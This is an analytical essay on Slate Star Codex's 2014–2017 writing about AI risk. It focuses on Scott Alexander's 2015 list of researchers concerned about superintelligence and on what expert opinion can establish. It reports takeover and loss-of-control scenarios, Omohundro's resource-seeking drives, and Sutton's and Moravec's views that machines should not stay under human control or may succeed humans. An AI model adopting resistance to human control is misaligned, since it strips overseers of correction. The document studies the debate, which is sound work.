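# Slate Star Codex on AI researchers and superintelligence risk, 2014 to 2017

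## Who was said to be worried about AI in 2014 and 2015

Slate Star Codex was a blog on medicine, politics, philosophy and how to read scientific studies. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who wrote under his first and middle names, started it in February 2013, while he was still in training. Between 2014 and 2017 he used it to argue that a future artificial intelligence (AI) might cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. He said that serious people in the field thought so too, and that some of them should start working on the problem right away. He called this danger "AI risk".

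Alexander is best read as a well-informed advocate with friends on one side of the debate. AI was not his field, and when a commenter on his 2015 list of worried researchers, Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, urged him to build a machine learning model, he answered that his programming skills "could fit in a thimble". But he knew people who worked on AI risk. From 2009 he had written, as "Yvain", for LessWrong, a forum on reasoning founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley that studied how to keep very intelligent machines safe. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, put MIRI's yearly budget at about $1 million. Alexander ended the 2015 list by thanking people at MIRI, and at a second organisation working for the same cause,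 for their help.

### The vocabulary

A superintelligence is a mind much more intelligent than any human, and in these texts it is always a hypothetical future AI. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, Brundage (2015) wrote that Bostrom used the word for a system far beyond human intelligence in virtually all areas. Human-level AI, the stage before superintelligence, does most or all human work as well as people do. Surveys define human-level AI differently. In one survey, Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked about machines that could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human, which is much easier than matching the best human at everything.

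Goal alignment means making an AI's goals match what people want. The posts also use the terms "control problem" and "friendly AI". GiveWell pointed out that the fear is that a very intelligent machine would pursue exactly the goal its makers had given it and that this goal would be flawed, not that the machine would misunderstand them. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, an AI told to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, turns the whole solar system, including people, into computing hardware to work on it.

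The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. Good reasoned in the 1960s that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. In a fast takeoff (or "hard takeoff"), AI would go from human-level to far above human-level within days or weeks, which would leave nobody time to correct a mistake in its goals. Someone can accept Good's argument and still expect the process to take decades. GiveWell offered chess as an example of slow progress, since programs needed decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

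### How the subject became public

Brundage recalled that until 2014, curious readers had to look for the subject in conference papers, edited volumes and a few books by journalists. In early May that year, The Independent published *Stephen Hawking*, a joint article by four scientists: Hawking, the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. The article compared humanity's attitude to AI with hearing from a superior alien civilisation that it will arrive in a few decades, and replying that we'll leave the lights on. One of the first famous warnings therefore had an AI researcher among its authors, a fact often missing from the later argument. The article was also less spontaneous than it may have looked, since, as Moss (2014) noted, Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of the Centre for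 the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, one of the institutes for which it made a case.

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the same summer. Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, argued against what he called the "null hypothesis", the view that nobody need take the future risks of AI seriously today. Brundage thought Bostrom had demolished this view, but found the book highly tentative in places and short of concrete proposals for governments and companies. The book's readers mattered as much to the public debate as its contents. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Bill Gates both recommended it.

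Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and said that with it "we're summoning the demon". The Week's *Bill Gates* printed the second remark next to Musk's wish for some regulatory oversight. Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that full AI could end the human race. Gates expressed milder concern on 28 January 2015, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. According to the text preserved in *Bill Gates on the dangers of A.I*, he expected machines to do many jobs for people first, without being superintelligent, and to become a concern a few decades after that. A week earlier he had told an interviewer that AI with conflicting goals deserved study, but that he did not want anyone to stop or slow research because of it, according to a passage that a LessWrong user copied out under the heading *Bill Gates*.

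The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tegmark and others had founded in 2014, brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were not at a closed conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. No journalists attended. The programme, in Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), covered jobs, the law and when human-level AI might come. Bostrom, Musk, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman spoke at a three-hour session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The organising committee included Russell, the founders of DeepMind, Google's director of research Peter Norvig, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

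On 11 January the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released an open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among that day's signatories. The letter had close to 7,000 signatories by the winter, when *AI Magazine* reprinted it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The text, still online as FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calls for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and to ensure that they do what people want. It does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", but an attached research agenda mentioned superintelligence among many other topics. A few days after the letter's release, Musk gave FLI $10 million for grants.

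That makes a signature hard to interpret. Selman, who helped to write the letter, said that it was partly meant to calm the press, and that a takeover by AI was "not that big of a worry for us". Horvitz, the third to sign, told an interviewer that he did not think people would lose control of AI. GiveWell admitted that it could not tell how many signatories meant to endorse work on loss of control. It reasoned that if they did, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously, and that if they did not, they had signed without much thought, which was also concerning because they were the people best placed to examine the risk. The second half of this argument proves little, because a signature that supports the same conclusion whatever the signatory meant is not evidence for that conclusion.

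### The reply: ask the people who build it

Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) made the counter-argument in the same month. It accused reporters of turning a sober letter into a warning of apocalypse by invoking Musk and Hawking, neither of whom worked on AI. The article is more careful than its title and concedes that some researchers in the field are "extremely concerned" about superintelligence. It places them "in the extreme minority" but gives no count. After Musk's gift, the magazine added a note admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in acting on superintelligence.

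Two weeks later, after Gates's remarks, Erik Sofge wrote Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). He had questioned Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, the founders of the AI company Vicarious; Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook; and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. He wrote that he had picked them for their research and experience, not for any opinion they had published. He concluded from their answers that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence, now or in the future. All four had signed the open letter. The magazine's March issue carried a shorter version, *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, in which Bengio said his colleagues did worry about fear-mongering, since someone who believed the claims might target AI researchers.

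In February the news site Fusion profiled Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford, founded the Google Brain project and moved to the Chinese search company Baidu. In the profile, now online at Splinter as *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he saw no realistic path from the software he built to software that turns evil. He said he did not work on preventing this for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars: it might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. The profile also mentioned a less calm colleague, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling his company to Google.

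In May 2015 the economics blog Marginal Revolution ran *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, a guest post by Ramez Naam, a former Microsoft manager. Naam began by observing that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, then quoted four people who were.

- Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, said that the popular fear confuses intelligence with autonomy: a smart computer does not thereby create its own goals or acquire a will.
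- Michael Littman of Brown University thought that automated trading and overreacting power grids were real concerns, and that computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" were not realistic.
- LeCun remarked that most people who ask whether an AI could remove its own safeguards are not AI researchers or even computer scientists.
- Ng doubted that the field was on the path to sentience and consciousness, and said that most of the people he talked to doubted it too.

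Naam, who said he was not an AI researcher, added that nobody would want to buy a self-driving car with opinions of its own.

These quotations are weak testimony about Bostrom's worry. Etzioni, Littman, Ng and Naam all deny that machines will wake up, want things or rebel, but the Riemann machine does none of that; it has the goal its makers gave it. LeCun's remark is about who asks the question and doesn't address the question itself. There were better arguments against an intelligence explosion, which would matter whoever made them, but Naam used none of them. *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* (Polhemus, 2015) summarizes a January article in which Littman cited the known difficulty of certain computational problems as an argument against runaway intelligence. Selman made a similar point to Popular Science. If each added variable doubles the work, a machine a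 million times faster can handle only about twenty more variables, so more computing power need not bring much more intelligence. Bengio told Sofge that AI might one day hit a "wall" of this sort, but that nobody knew enough to offer more than an informed guess.

### Alexander's account of the moving objection

Alexander answered Naam within days. He wrote that when he became interested in AI risk around 2007, the usual response was to come back once anyone believed in it "besides random Internet crackpots". After Gates, Hawking, Musk and many academics said they were concerned, "we came back", and the response became that a few outsiders might believe it, but never the real experts. He quoted Sofge's article, the profile of Ng and Naam's post as examples, and complained that they all relied on the same few "cherry-picked" researchers and stopped there.

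The second half of Alexander's story is accurate, at least for Sofge and Naam. The first half relies on his memory. He named nobody who had made the objection in 2007, and those who did may not have been the same people who wrote for Popular Science in 2015. Critics who had never asked for celebrity support were not changing their standard when they discounted it. The press was also less uniform than his paraphrase suggests, since Popular Science had acknowledged in January that some researchers were extremely concerned, and the profile of Ng had included Hassabis.

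Part of the trouble was that the two sides were arguing about three different claims, often in the same paragraph.

The existence claim is that some leading AI researchers are concerned about AI risk. One good example is enough to establish it, and Russell had supplied one in May 2014. A prevalence claim is about what share of AI researchers are concerned, and nobody can establish it without counting the whole field or taking a fair sample. The priority claim is that AI risk deserves work now, ahead of other uses of researchers' time. A head-count can't settle this claim, because the field may be neglecting something urgent even if only one researcher in twenty is worried, and it may be right to wait even if everyone is worried, if there is nothing useful to do yet.

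Ng's remark about Mars was about research priorities, and he allowed that AI might turn evil some day. Selman also addressed priorities, but he differed from Ng in thinking that superintelligence was a job for "a few people". Sofge made a claim about how common worry was among researchers, based on four interviews. By his last paragraph, he was claiming instead that researchers saw superintelligence as a "low-priority research topic", which is compatible with a fair amount of worry. Naam asked what AI researchers think and cited four of them in answer.

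Alexander replied with a list of names. Katja Grace, who studied expert opinion on AI, wrote in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (2017) that a good collection of quotations can show that worry is no longer a fringe view, but tells readers little unless they know how many names there are in total. That limit applies to both Alexander's list and Naam's four names. Naam's names show that some distinguished researchers were unworried, which Alexander had not denied.

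### The posts

Alexander had touched on the subject before the quarrel with Naam. In "Meditations on Moloch" he argued that competition pushes people to sacrifice everything else they value, and that a superintelligence with human values might be the only thing able to stop it. The posts that matter here are these:

- 30 July 2014: "Meditations on Moloch".
- 22 May 2015: "AI Researchers On AI Risk", the list.
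- 29 May 2015: "No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work", on why the work should start early.
- September 2016: the "Superintelligence FAQ", an introduction for newcomers in the form of questions and answers.
- September and October 2016: an experiment on which essays about AI risk persuade readers, and its results.
- June 2017: Slate Star Codex on a new survey by Grace and colleagues, who wrote to 1,634 experts and received 352 responses.

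## The 2015 list of AI researchers who saw a risk

Alexander published his answer to Naam on 22 May 2015 and called its core "kind of a counter-list". The list has twelve names, each with a few lines on the person's career and something the person had said or written. The careers were a large part of his argument, because Sofge and Naam had maintained that the worried people were outsiders and Alexander needed to name people who clearly were not.

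Alexander set three conditions for inclusion. A person had to be among the most prestigious in the field, meaning a full professor at a good school with many highly cited papers or a very well respected scientist at a big company. They also had to work in AI and machine learning, and to have made "multiple strong statements" in support of some view about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". The singularity is a popular name for the upheaval that an intelligence explosion would bring. Alexander invited readers to object to names or suggest others, and in a note at the foot of the post he reminded himself to look into Fredkin and Minsky, two pioneers of computing at MIT. The people he thanked for their help came from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, and he did not say which names or quotations they had supplied.

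The "and/or" is the most important part of these conditions, because it lets the list include a researcher who expects superintelligence in thirty years and is eager for it. Such a researcher does not contradict Sofge, who had written that researchers were not worried. Readers could easily miss this. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI researchers say about risks from AI*, shared the list with FLI's readers two days later and called it a comprehensive review of what prominent researchers thought about the risks.

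### The warnings

Stuart Russell is the strongest entry. He wrote on his website that AI had operated for over fifty years on the assumption that more intelligence is always better. He added that the field was likely to succeed, and that unconstrained success would bring "huge risks and huge benefits". He compared AI with nuclear fusion, where researchers treat containment as one of the main problems of their own field, and he expected control and safety to become central to AI in the same way. In a piece for the website Edge, he warned that very capable machines with the wrong values could cause "species-ending problems".

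In the same piece, Russell answered people who saw no conceivable risk for centuries. He recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had confidently declared that nobody would ever extract atomic energy in a practical way, less than twenty-four hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason to distrust an expert's "never", but it gives no reason to expect AI soon, because people don't retell the confident denials that held up. Alexander also quoted Russell's report that senior colleagues, whom Russell did not name, had shown no concern in public but were privately changing their minds.

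David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, had influenced the algorithms of the chess computer Deep Blue. Alexander quoted him from three sources, two of them written by other people. A Pittsburgh newspaper reported that McAllester thought machines would inevitably design better versions of themselves, and that he called the result an "incredibly dangerous scenario". Someone who had talked with him at a meeting on the long-term future of AI reported that he thought the singularity could come within a couple of decades and would certainly come eventually.

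McAllester was calmer on his own blog. He wrote that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, and repeated the estimate of John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, that it would take between five and five hundred years. Given that uncertainty, it seemed "prudent" to him to think about friendly AI. But he also wrote that the early stages of general AI would be safe and provide a way to test ideas for controlling later stages. He took the risk seriously but expected to have time to experiment.

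Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is the clearest case of a researcher who gave both a warning and an early date. He concluded in his doctoral dissertation that a superintelligent machine would have close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring an age of prosperity. In a later interview, he predicted that AI would pass the human level in the mid-2020s, though many people would not accept that it had. He expected the risks to start to matter in practice after that, and things to get "really crazy" some time between 2025 and 2040.

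Steve Omohundro's entry is based on his paper *Basic AI Drives*, in which he argued that advanced AI systems would tend to develop certain drives, such as gathering resources, whatever goals their makers had given them. Alexander quoted the conclusion, a plain warning in which Omohundro called it essential to understand these drives and said the matter might become critical "soon". Omohundro only loosely meets the condition about prestige. He had been a professor at the University of Illinois but by then ran his own think tank for making intelligent technology beneficial, so a hostile reader could have called him a campaigner.

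Alexander's only source for Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, was Amazon's description of a book that would not be published until August. According to the description, the move from human-level AI to superintelligence could be very rapid, some superhuman systems "might go rogue", and the singularity is both an existential threat and an existential opportunity. The description is decent evidence that Shanahan took the subject seriously, but it doesn't reliably show how worried he was, because publishers write such descriptions to sell books.

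### Early dates and milder worries

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a professor at the University of Lugano and a leading builder of neural networks, had written in the book *Singularity Hypotheses* that an intelligence explosion would come within a few decades if trends continued. When a Reddit user asked him about AI risk, he replied that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable" and offered a partial remedy, the Gödel machine. This self-modifying program, which Schmidhuber had devised, changes its own code only when it can prove that the change is good according to its initial goals. Its builder therefore has a chance to set it on the right path at the start.

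Schmidhuber then withdrew most of this reassurance. He said that other people might give their Gödel machines different goals, that the machines would compete, and that some goals would suit the physical universe better than others. A proof that one machine will keep its original goal does not protect anyone from another machine with a worse goal. Schmidhuber did not say what would happen to people, and his answer is best read as polite agreement with someone else's warning.

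Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College, wrote on his website that since 2006 he had taken very seriously the idea that superhuman AI might arrive in 20 to 30 years. He knew that he was "going out on a limb" among scientists. He attributed his view to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, which he found sensational but compelling, and to the progress he had seen in his own field. He said almost nothing about whether superhuman AI would be dangerous. He wrote that he was "definitely not in the super-optimistic camp" but meant to state facts and keep his opinions mostly to himself.

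### Moravec, Sutton and Hutter

Hans Moravec, a roboticist formerly at Carnegie Mellon University, expected human-level machines by 2040 and machines that surpass us by 2050. Alexander again relied on Amazon's description of a book. According to that description, Moravec "embraces" a future in which machines rule the world and regards robots as our evolutionary heirs. It quotes him on a cyberspace full of superminds whose affairs are to human concerns "as ours are to those of bacteria". Moravec could have accepted much of what Bostrom expected but disagreed with him about whether it would be bad.

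Richard Sutton, of the University of Alberta, co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, the method of training a program through rewards. In a talk at an FLI conference, he said there was a significant chance of human-level AI within the lifetimes of everyone present. He said the machines would not be under human control, and that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries". He wanted social, legal, political and cultural mechanisms to make sure this worked out well, and added that conventional humans would inevitably become less important.

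Sutton was asking how people and machines could live together once people were no longer in charge, and he thought the danger lay in trying to keep the machines enslaved. The outline in the slides of his *Creating Human-level AI* ends with "The hard problem: Sharing power". The line about adversaries sounds like Bostrom only when it is read out of context. Sutton did see a possible bad outcome and call for preparation, but MIRI's researchers were working on goal alignment, and much of the work they wanted done would have looked to him like part of the problem.

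Marcus Hutter, of the Australian National University, is the hardest case. Alexander built the entry from the conclusions of Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a list of thirteen bullet points that Hutter introduced as speculative. Alexander joined seven of them into continuous prose and replaced the other six with an ellipsis. Those six contain most of Hutter's doubts. In them he predicted that ordinary humans would soon be unable to recognise the explosion as one of intelligence, asked in what sense it would then have happened, and raised the possibility that intelligence has an upper limit.

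The quotation ends with Hutter's prediction that "the value of an individual life suddenly drops, with drastic consequences". Hutter was writing about simulated people and AIs, though in a list about AI risk the line reads like a threat to the reader. Software is easy to copy, so a life that runs as software would be easy to replace, and he expected people to value it less, much as machines had made physical labour less valuable. One of his examples is a person who takes up a dangerous pastime because, if it goes wrong, yesterday's backup copy can carry on.

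Other passages in the paper would have served Alexander much better. Hutter distinguished an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, from an outward one, in which computers of fixed efficiency take up ever more matter. Humans could watch an inward explosion from a safe distance, but in an outward one they would have to compete for resources with minds superior to their own, and could probably only flee. The expansion would soon outrun them, "ending or converting" their existence. Hutter also wrote that people might choose the machines' first goals but that "ultimately we will lose control". AIs would build more AIs, and those with the goal of acquiring more computing resources would crowd out those without it.

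Hutter described how humanity might end but declined to say whether that would be bad. He explained that he had considered only which futures were plausible, and that what is desirable is "necessarily subjective" and beyond the scope of the article. He met Alexander's condition as written because he thought a singularity might happen this century, but it would be a stretch to call him worried.

Moravec, Sutton and Hutter still belong in an answer to Naam, because they did not treat superintelligence as close to fantasy, as Naam's experts had. Moravec was pleased by the prospect of machines superseding humans, but readers who are not can still learn from him that an eminent roboticist thought it likely.

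### What Turing and Good wrote

Alexander attributed the Turing quotation to a paper called "Can Digital Machines Think?" The BBC broadcast Turing's talk *Can digital computers think?* on 15 May 1951, but the quoted sentences are not in it. They come from *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk he gave at about the same time on a radio discussion programme called The '51 Society. In the quotation, Turing says that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control".

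The ellipsis before the second remark replaces Turing's reason for the "therefore", which is that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Alexander also cut the end of the sentence, where Turing refers to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel about a country that has destroyed its machines for fear of them. *Irony with a Point* (2023) treats the passage as irony with a serious purpose, aimed at intellectuals who are afraid of losing their jobs. Muehlhauser had already made the same two cuts in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI risk. At the time of Alexander's thanks, Muehlhauser was the director of MIRI, though about to leave.

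*Can Digital Computers Think?*, the talk that Alexander named by mistake, contains a better warning. In it, Turing asked where people would be if a machine thought more intelligently than they do. He said that even if they could keep it subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He called this a "new danger" and "certainly something which can give us anxiety". He thought that if the danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, a much longer period than most people mean by "near-term".

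Good's case is similar. Alexander ended the quotation with the claim that the first ultraintelligent machine "is the last invention that man need ever make". Good (1966) had added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which is the only part of the sentence about risk. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat had complained that people commonly leave out this condition, and that they also usually omit the opening sentence of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good was afraid of losing control of such a machine but still wanted somebody to build one quickly.

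Good's earlier and later views were darker. In a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he wrote that an explosion of machine design might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1998, aged 82, he wrote a short third-person autobiography for an award ceremony, but nobody read it out. Barrat obtained a copy from Good's assistant. In it Good wrote that he thought "we are lemmings" and suspected that "survival" in his famous opening sentence should now be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

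Alexander's careless quotation therefore hurt his case more than it helped. Turing and Good both wrote passages that would have justified listing them as worried about the risk, but he didn't quote the best ones from either man.

### How many were worried

The table sorts the names by what the words in Alexander's post support, before any correction from the originals.

| Researcher | Where the words come from | What they support |
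|---|---|---|
| Russell | His website; an article for Edge | Warning of catastrophe |
| McAllester | A newspaper; a report of a chat; his blog | Warning of catastrophe, date very uncertain |
| Legg | Dissertation; interview | Warning of catastrophe, early date |
| Omohundro | Research paper | Warning about dangerous drives |
| Shanahan | Description of a forthcoming book | Existential threat and opportunity |
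| Schmidhuber | Book; Reddit answer | Early date, mild agreement with Russell |
| Sutton | Conference talk | Early date, call for preparation, acceptance of a smaller human role |
| Davison | His website | Early date |
| Hutter | Research paper | Possible singularity this century |
| Moravec | Description of a book | Early date, welcome for machines as heirs |
| Turing | Radio talk | Machines take control, no date |
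| Good | Research paper | Intelligence explosion, no date |

Counting only stated concern about risk leaves five of the twelve: Russell, McAllester, Legg, Omohundro and Shanahan. Shanahan's inclusion rests on a bookseller's description, and a stricter count that excludes it leaves four. A more generous count adds Schmidhuber, who agreed with Russell, and Sutton, who wanted mechanisms in place, to the original five, for a total of seven. Good also qualifies if the full texts are considered, as does Turing, though less clearly. Moravec, Hutter and Davison do not qualify on any of these counts.

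The people on the list are also less independent of one another than they look. Legg took his doctorate at the Dalle Molle Institute in Switzerland, where Hutter had worked, and the two had published a formal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The passage that Alexander took from Legg's dissertation restates that definition almost word for word. Russell credited Omohundro and Bostrom with the argument he was making, and Omohundro cited Yudkowsky. Because several of these people were developing a shared line of thought, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of separate discoveries would be, though this doesn't make them wrong.

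Four names are plenty to show that some AI researchers saw a risk, since Russell alone would be enough. Including the other eight makes worry look more common in the field than the quotations can show, and the list quotes no worry from three of them.

### Where they have stood since

Russell's concern grew into a research programme. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) discusses his *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers. One chapter covers the debate over AI risk, and others cover his own approach to the problem and the misuse of existing AI. Alexander points out that the book cites Slate Star Codex. In March 2023 Russell was the second signatory listed on *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking AI laboratories to temporarily stop training their most powerful systems. The first was Yoshua Bengio, whom Sofge had cited in support of the other side.

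In 2023, Legg, Bengio and Hassabis signed a Center for AI Safety statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Legg was by then chief AGI (artificial general intelligence) scientist at Google DeepMind, one of the companies building the technology. The statement was a more direct warning than anything Alexander had been able to quote from him in 2015.

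Sutton moved in the opposite direction, or perhaps only stated his existing view more plainly. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he argues against "centralized control based on fear/safety" and for decentralized cooperation among both machines and people. He describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, to be met "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The abstract is undated, but his description of today's AI as learning from human data fits the years of large language models. His position would have surprised anyone who took his 2015 entry as support for safety work, unless they had seen the last line of his outline.

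In 2023 a LessWrong user who remembered Alexander's post asked for a current list in *List of notable people who believe in AI X-risk* ("X-risk" is short for existential risk). A reply reproduced the extinction statement and its signatories, and advised anyone who made a new list not to put Elon Musk at the top. The statement served Alexander's purpose much better than his own list had, because its signatories had all endorsed the same sentence about extinction. Readers of Alexander's list had to work out from a bookseller's description whether Moravec was alarmed or delighted.

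## What the opinion of experts can show about AI risk

Alexander's list makes a short argument:

1. The critics say that no real expert in AI worries about superintelligence.
2. Russell, McAllester and Legg are real experts in AI, and they worry about it.
3. So the critics are wrong.

The argument is valid and its second premise is true, but a critic can dispute the first. "AI researchers are not worried" could mean that none of them are, which Russell's example alone refutes. It could also mean that AI researchers are generally not worried, which can be true despite exceptions, just as "the Dutch are tall" can be true even though some Dutch people are short. Sofge's article allows both readings, and Alexander's list doesn't refute the second because it doesn't settle how common worry is among AI researchers.

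Some AI experts worry about the risk, so the worry isn't confined to people who don't understand the technology. The profile of Ng that Alexander quoted in Slate Star Codex explained the worry by saying that people like Musk and Hawking were "not intimately familiar with today's technologies". Russell may be mistaken, but he co-wrote the standard AI textbook, so that explanation doesn't apply to him.

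His worry is much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Testimony is good evidence when people would have been unlikely to give it if it were false. In a large field, a few people would probably worry about superintelligence even if it weren't dangerous. Counting experts can't settle the priority claim either.

Some of Alexander's readers drew stronger conclusions from his list than it supports. One commenter compared AI risk to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands money by threatening a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. Another, called Planet, replied that the chance was not tiny, because "a bunch of researchers" were concerned, and that this was more or less equivalent to global warming in climatology. But climatologists' authority comes from very wide agreement among them, whereas Alexander listed twelve researchers, five of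 whom were worried.

### Insiders, outsiders and sailors

The best objection in the comments came from Harald K, who had taken Ng's course and admitted that this might have biased him. He thought an unreasonable number of astrophysicists believed in past or present microbial life on Mars, and his explanation was that people who are optimistic about such things are more likely to become astrophysicists. He found it no more surprising that some AI researchers believed in superintelligence. This is an argument from selection bias. If experts held a belief before they gained their expertise, the expertise did not lead them to it.

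Alexander answered that he did not mind people dismissing AI researchers as biased, as long as they did not also dismiss everyone else as ignorant, "because otherwise you've successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone". Steve Johnson, another commenter, replied that both groups could well be untrustworthy, for different reasons.

Johnson is right in principle that a question may have no group of people worth trusting on it. But anyone who adopts his position must also stop citing Ng and LeCun, and the articles Alexander was answering depended on their authority. Johnson seemed willing to accept this, since he said that there was no such thing as an AI expert because nobody could define intelligence.

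A commenter called Doctor Mist thought that the danger of AI did not depend on how intelligence is defined. He imagined a program that screens his phone calls, with orders to put his wife through as fast as possible. Once he lets it manage his bank account, it could spend his money on a private fibre-optic line to save a hundredth of a second. Having read about poison on Wikipedia, it could also poison a car salesman who keeps tying up the line. Readers can look for holes in this story without defining intelligence or relying on anyone's opinion.

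Harald K's objection is also weaker than it first seems. People who enter AI because they believe in it will tend to overrate its chance of success, so there is good reason to discount the early dates given by Davison and Schmidhuber. But this bias gives little reason to discount Russell's warning, since enthusiasm for a field does not usually lead people to conclude that its success might kill everyone. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) described motives for AI researchers to play down the risk. Their careers, funding and stock options depend on unobstructed development, and some of them fear that talk of danger will bring regulation or cost them grants. Yampolskiy works on AI safety and acknowledged that he would benefit if that field flourished. If he is right about these motives, fewer researchers may be worried, or say that they are, than if they judged by the evidence alone.

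Another objection is that AI researchers are the wrong experts to ask. Sailors know the ocean, and the ocean has a good deal to do with global warming, but nobody would settle climate science by asking sailors. Yampolskiy similarly argued that someone who knows everything about cement need not know where to put the emergency exits. He meant this as a reason to discount AI researchers who are sceptical of the risk. It is equally a reason to discount Alexander's list, because Alexander chose people for their standing in AI, whether or not they had studied its dangers. Alexander had similar doubts, writing near the end of the same post that he saw less evidence than he would like that most AI researchers with opinions understood the possibility of a fast takeoff, or any of the technical work on the problem. Someone who believes that should not expect to learn much from the field's opinion, whatever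 it is.

The comparison with sailors goes too far, though, because AI researchers do have expertise on part of the question. They are better placed than most people to judge whether current methods could lead to human-level AI and whether a program could usefully redesign itself. Their work gives them no special insight into whether people can state precisely what they want or whether rival companies would stop in time. A prediction of catastrophe depends on both kinds of judgment.

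Asking the people who study AI risk for a living doesn't help much either. Few would take up such work without already being worried, so Harald K's objection applies more strongly to them. Yampolskiy wrote of a "broad consensus" in the AI safety community that the risk deserves resources, which is unsurprising for the same reason. He cited open letters with thousands of signatures in support, but by the end of the paper he argued that facts "are not subject to a vote" and that a worried minority might be right, as the first believers in continental drift were. He proposed that juries of scientists from outside the field weigh the evidence. After hearing the experts, the jurors would have to judge the arguments for themselves, much as ordinary readers must.

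### Lists and counts

Alexander accused his opponents of cherry-picking, and they could have accused him of the same thing. In a field of 200 eminent researchers, a blogger could find ten who are worried and a critic could find ten who are calm, whether 5% of the field is worried, or 95%, or any share in between. Two such lists would therefore show very little about how opinion in the field is divided.

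Individual experts disagree so widely about AI risk that anyone can find one who supports the conclusion they want. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Yampolskiy, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, with LeCun, who thought it effectively zero.

Alexander's list is defensible because he offered it as a counter-list, to establish the existence claim, and picking examples is a legitimate way to do that. Neither an author nor a reader can legitimately use picked examples to say what experts in general believe. The sceptical blogger MacDonald, in *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, concluded that "they don't", based on ten AI experts who had answered that question on the website Metafact. Six had said that an existential threat was unlikely, two extremely unlikely, one likely and one near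 certain. MacDonald reported the answers on both sides, which neither Naam nor Alexander had done, but ten people who chose to answer a question on a website are not a representative sample of the field. He also looked up each expert's citation count, and the three least cited of his eight doubters had 246, 402 and 755 citations. Alexander wanted professors with "lots of highly-cited papers", so he would probably have excluded them.

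Oren Etzioni, one of the four people Naam had quoted, improved on both kinds of list in one respect, because he surveyed a defined group and counted their answers. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, a title it gives for significant and sustained contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, it contained one question, which gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when the fellows thought we would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

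| Answer | Share of replies | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

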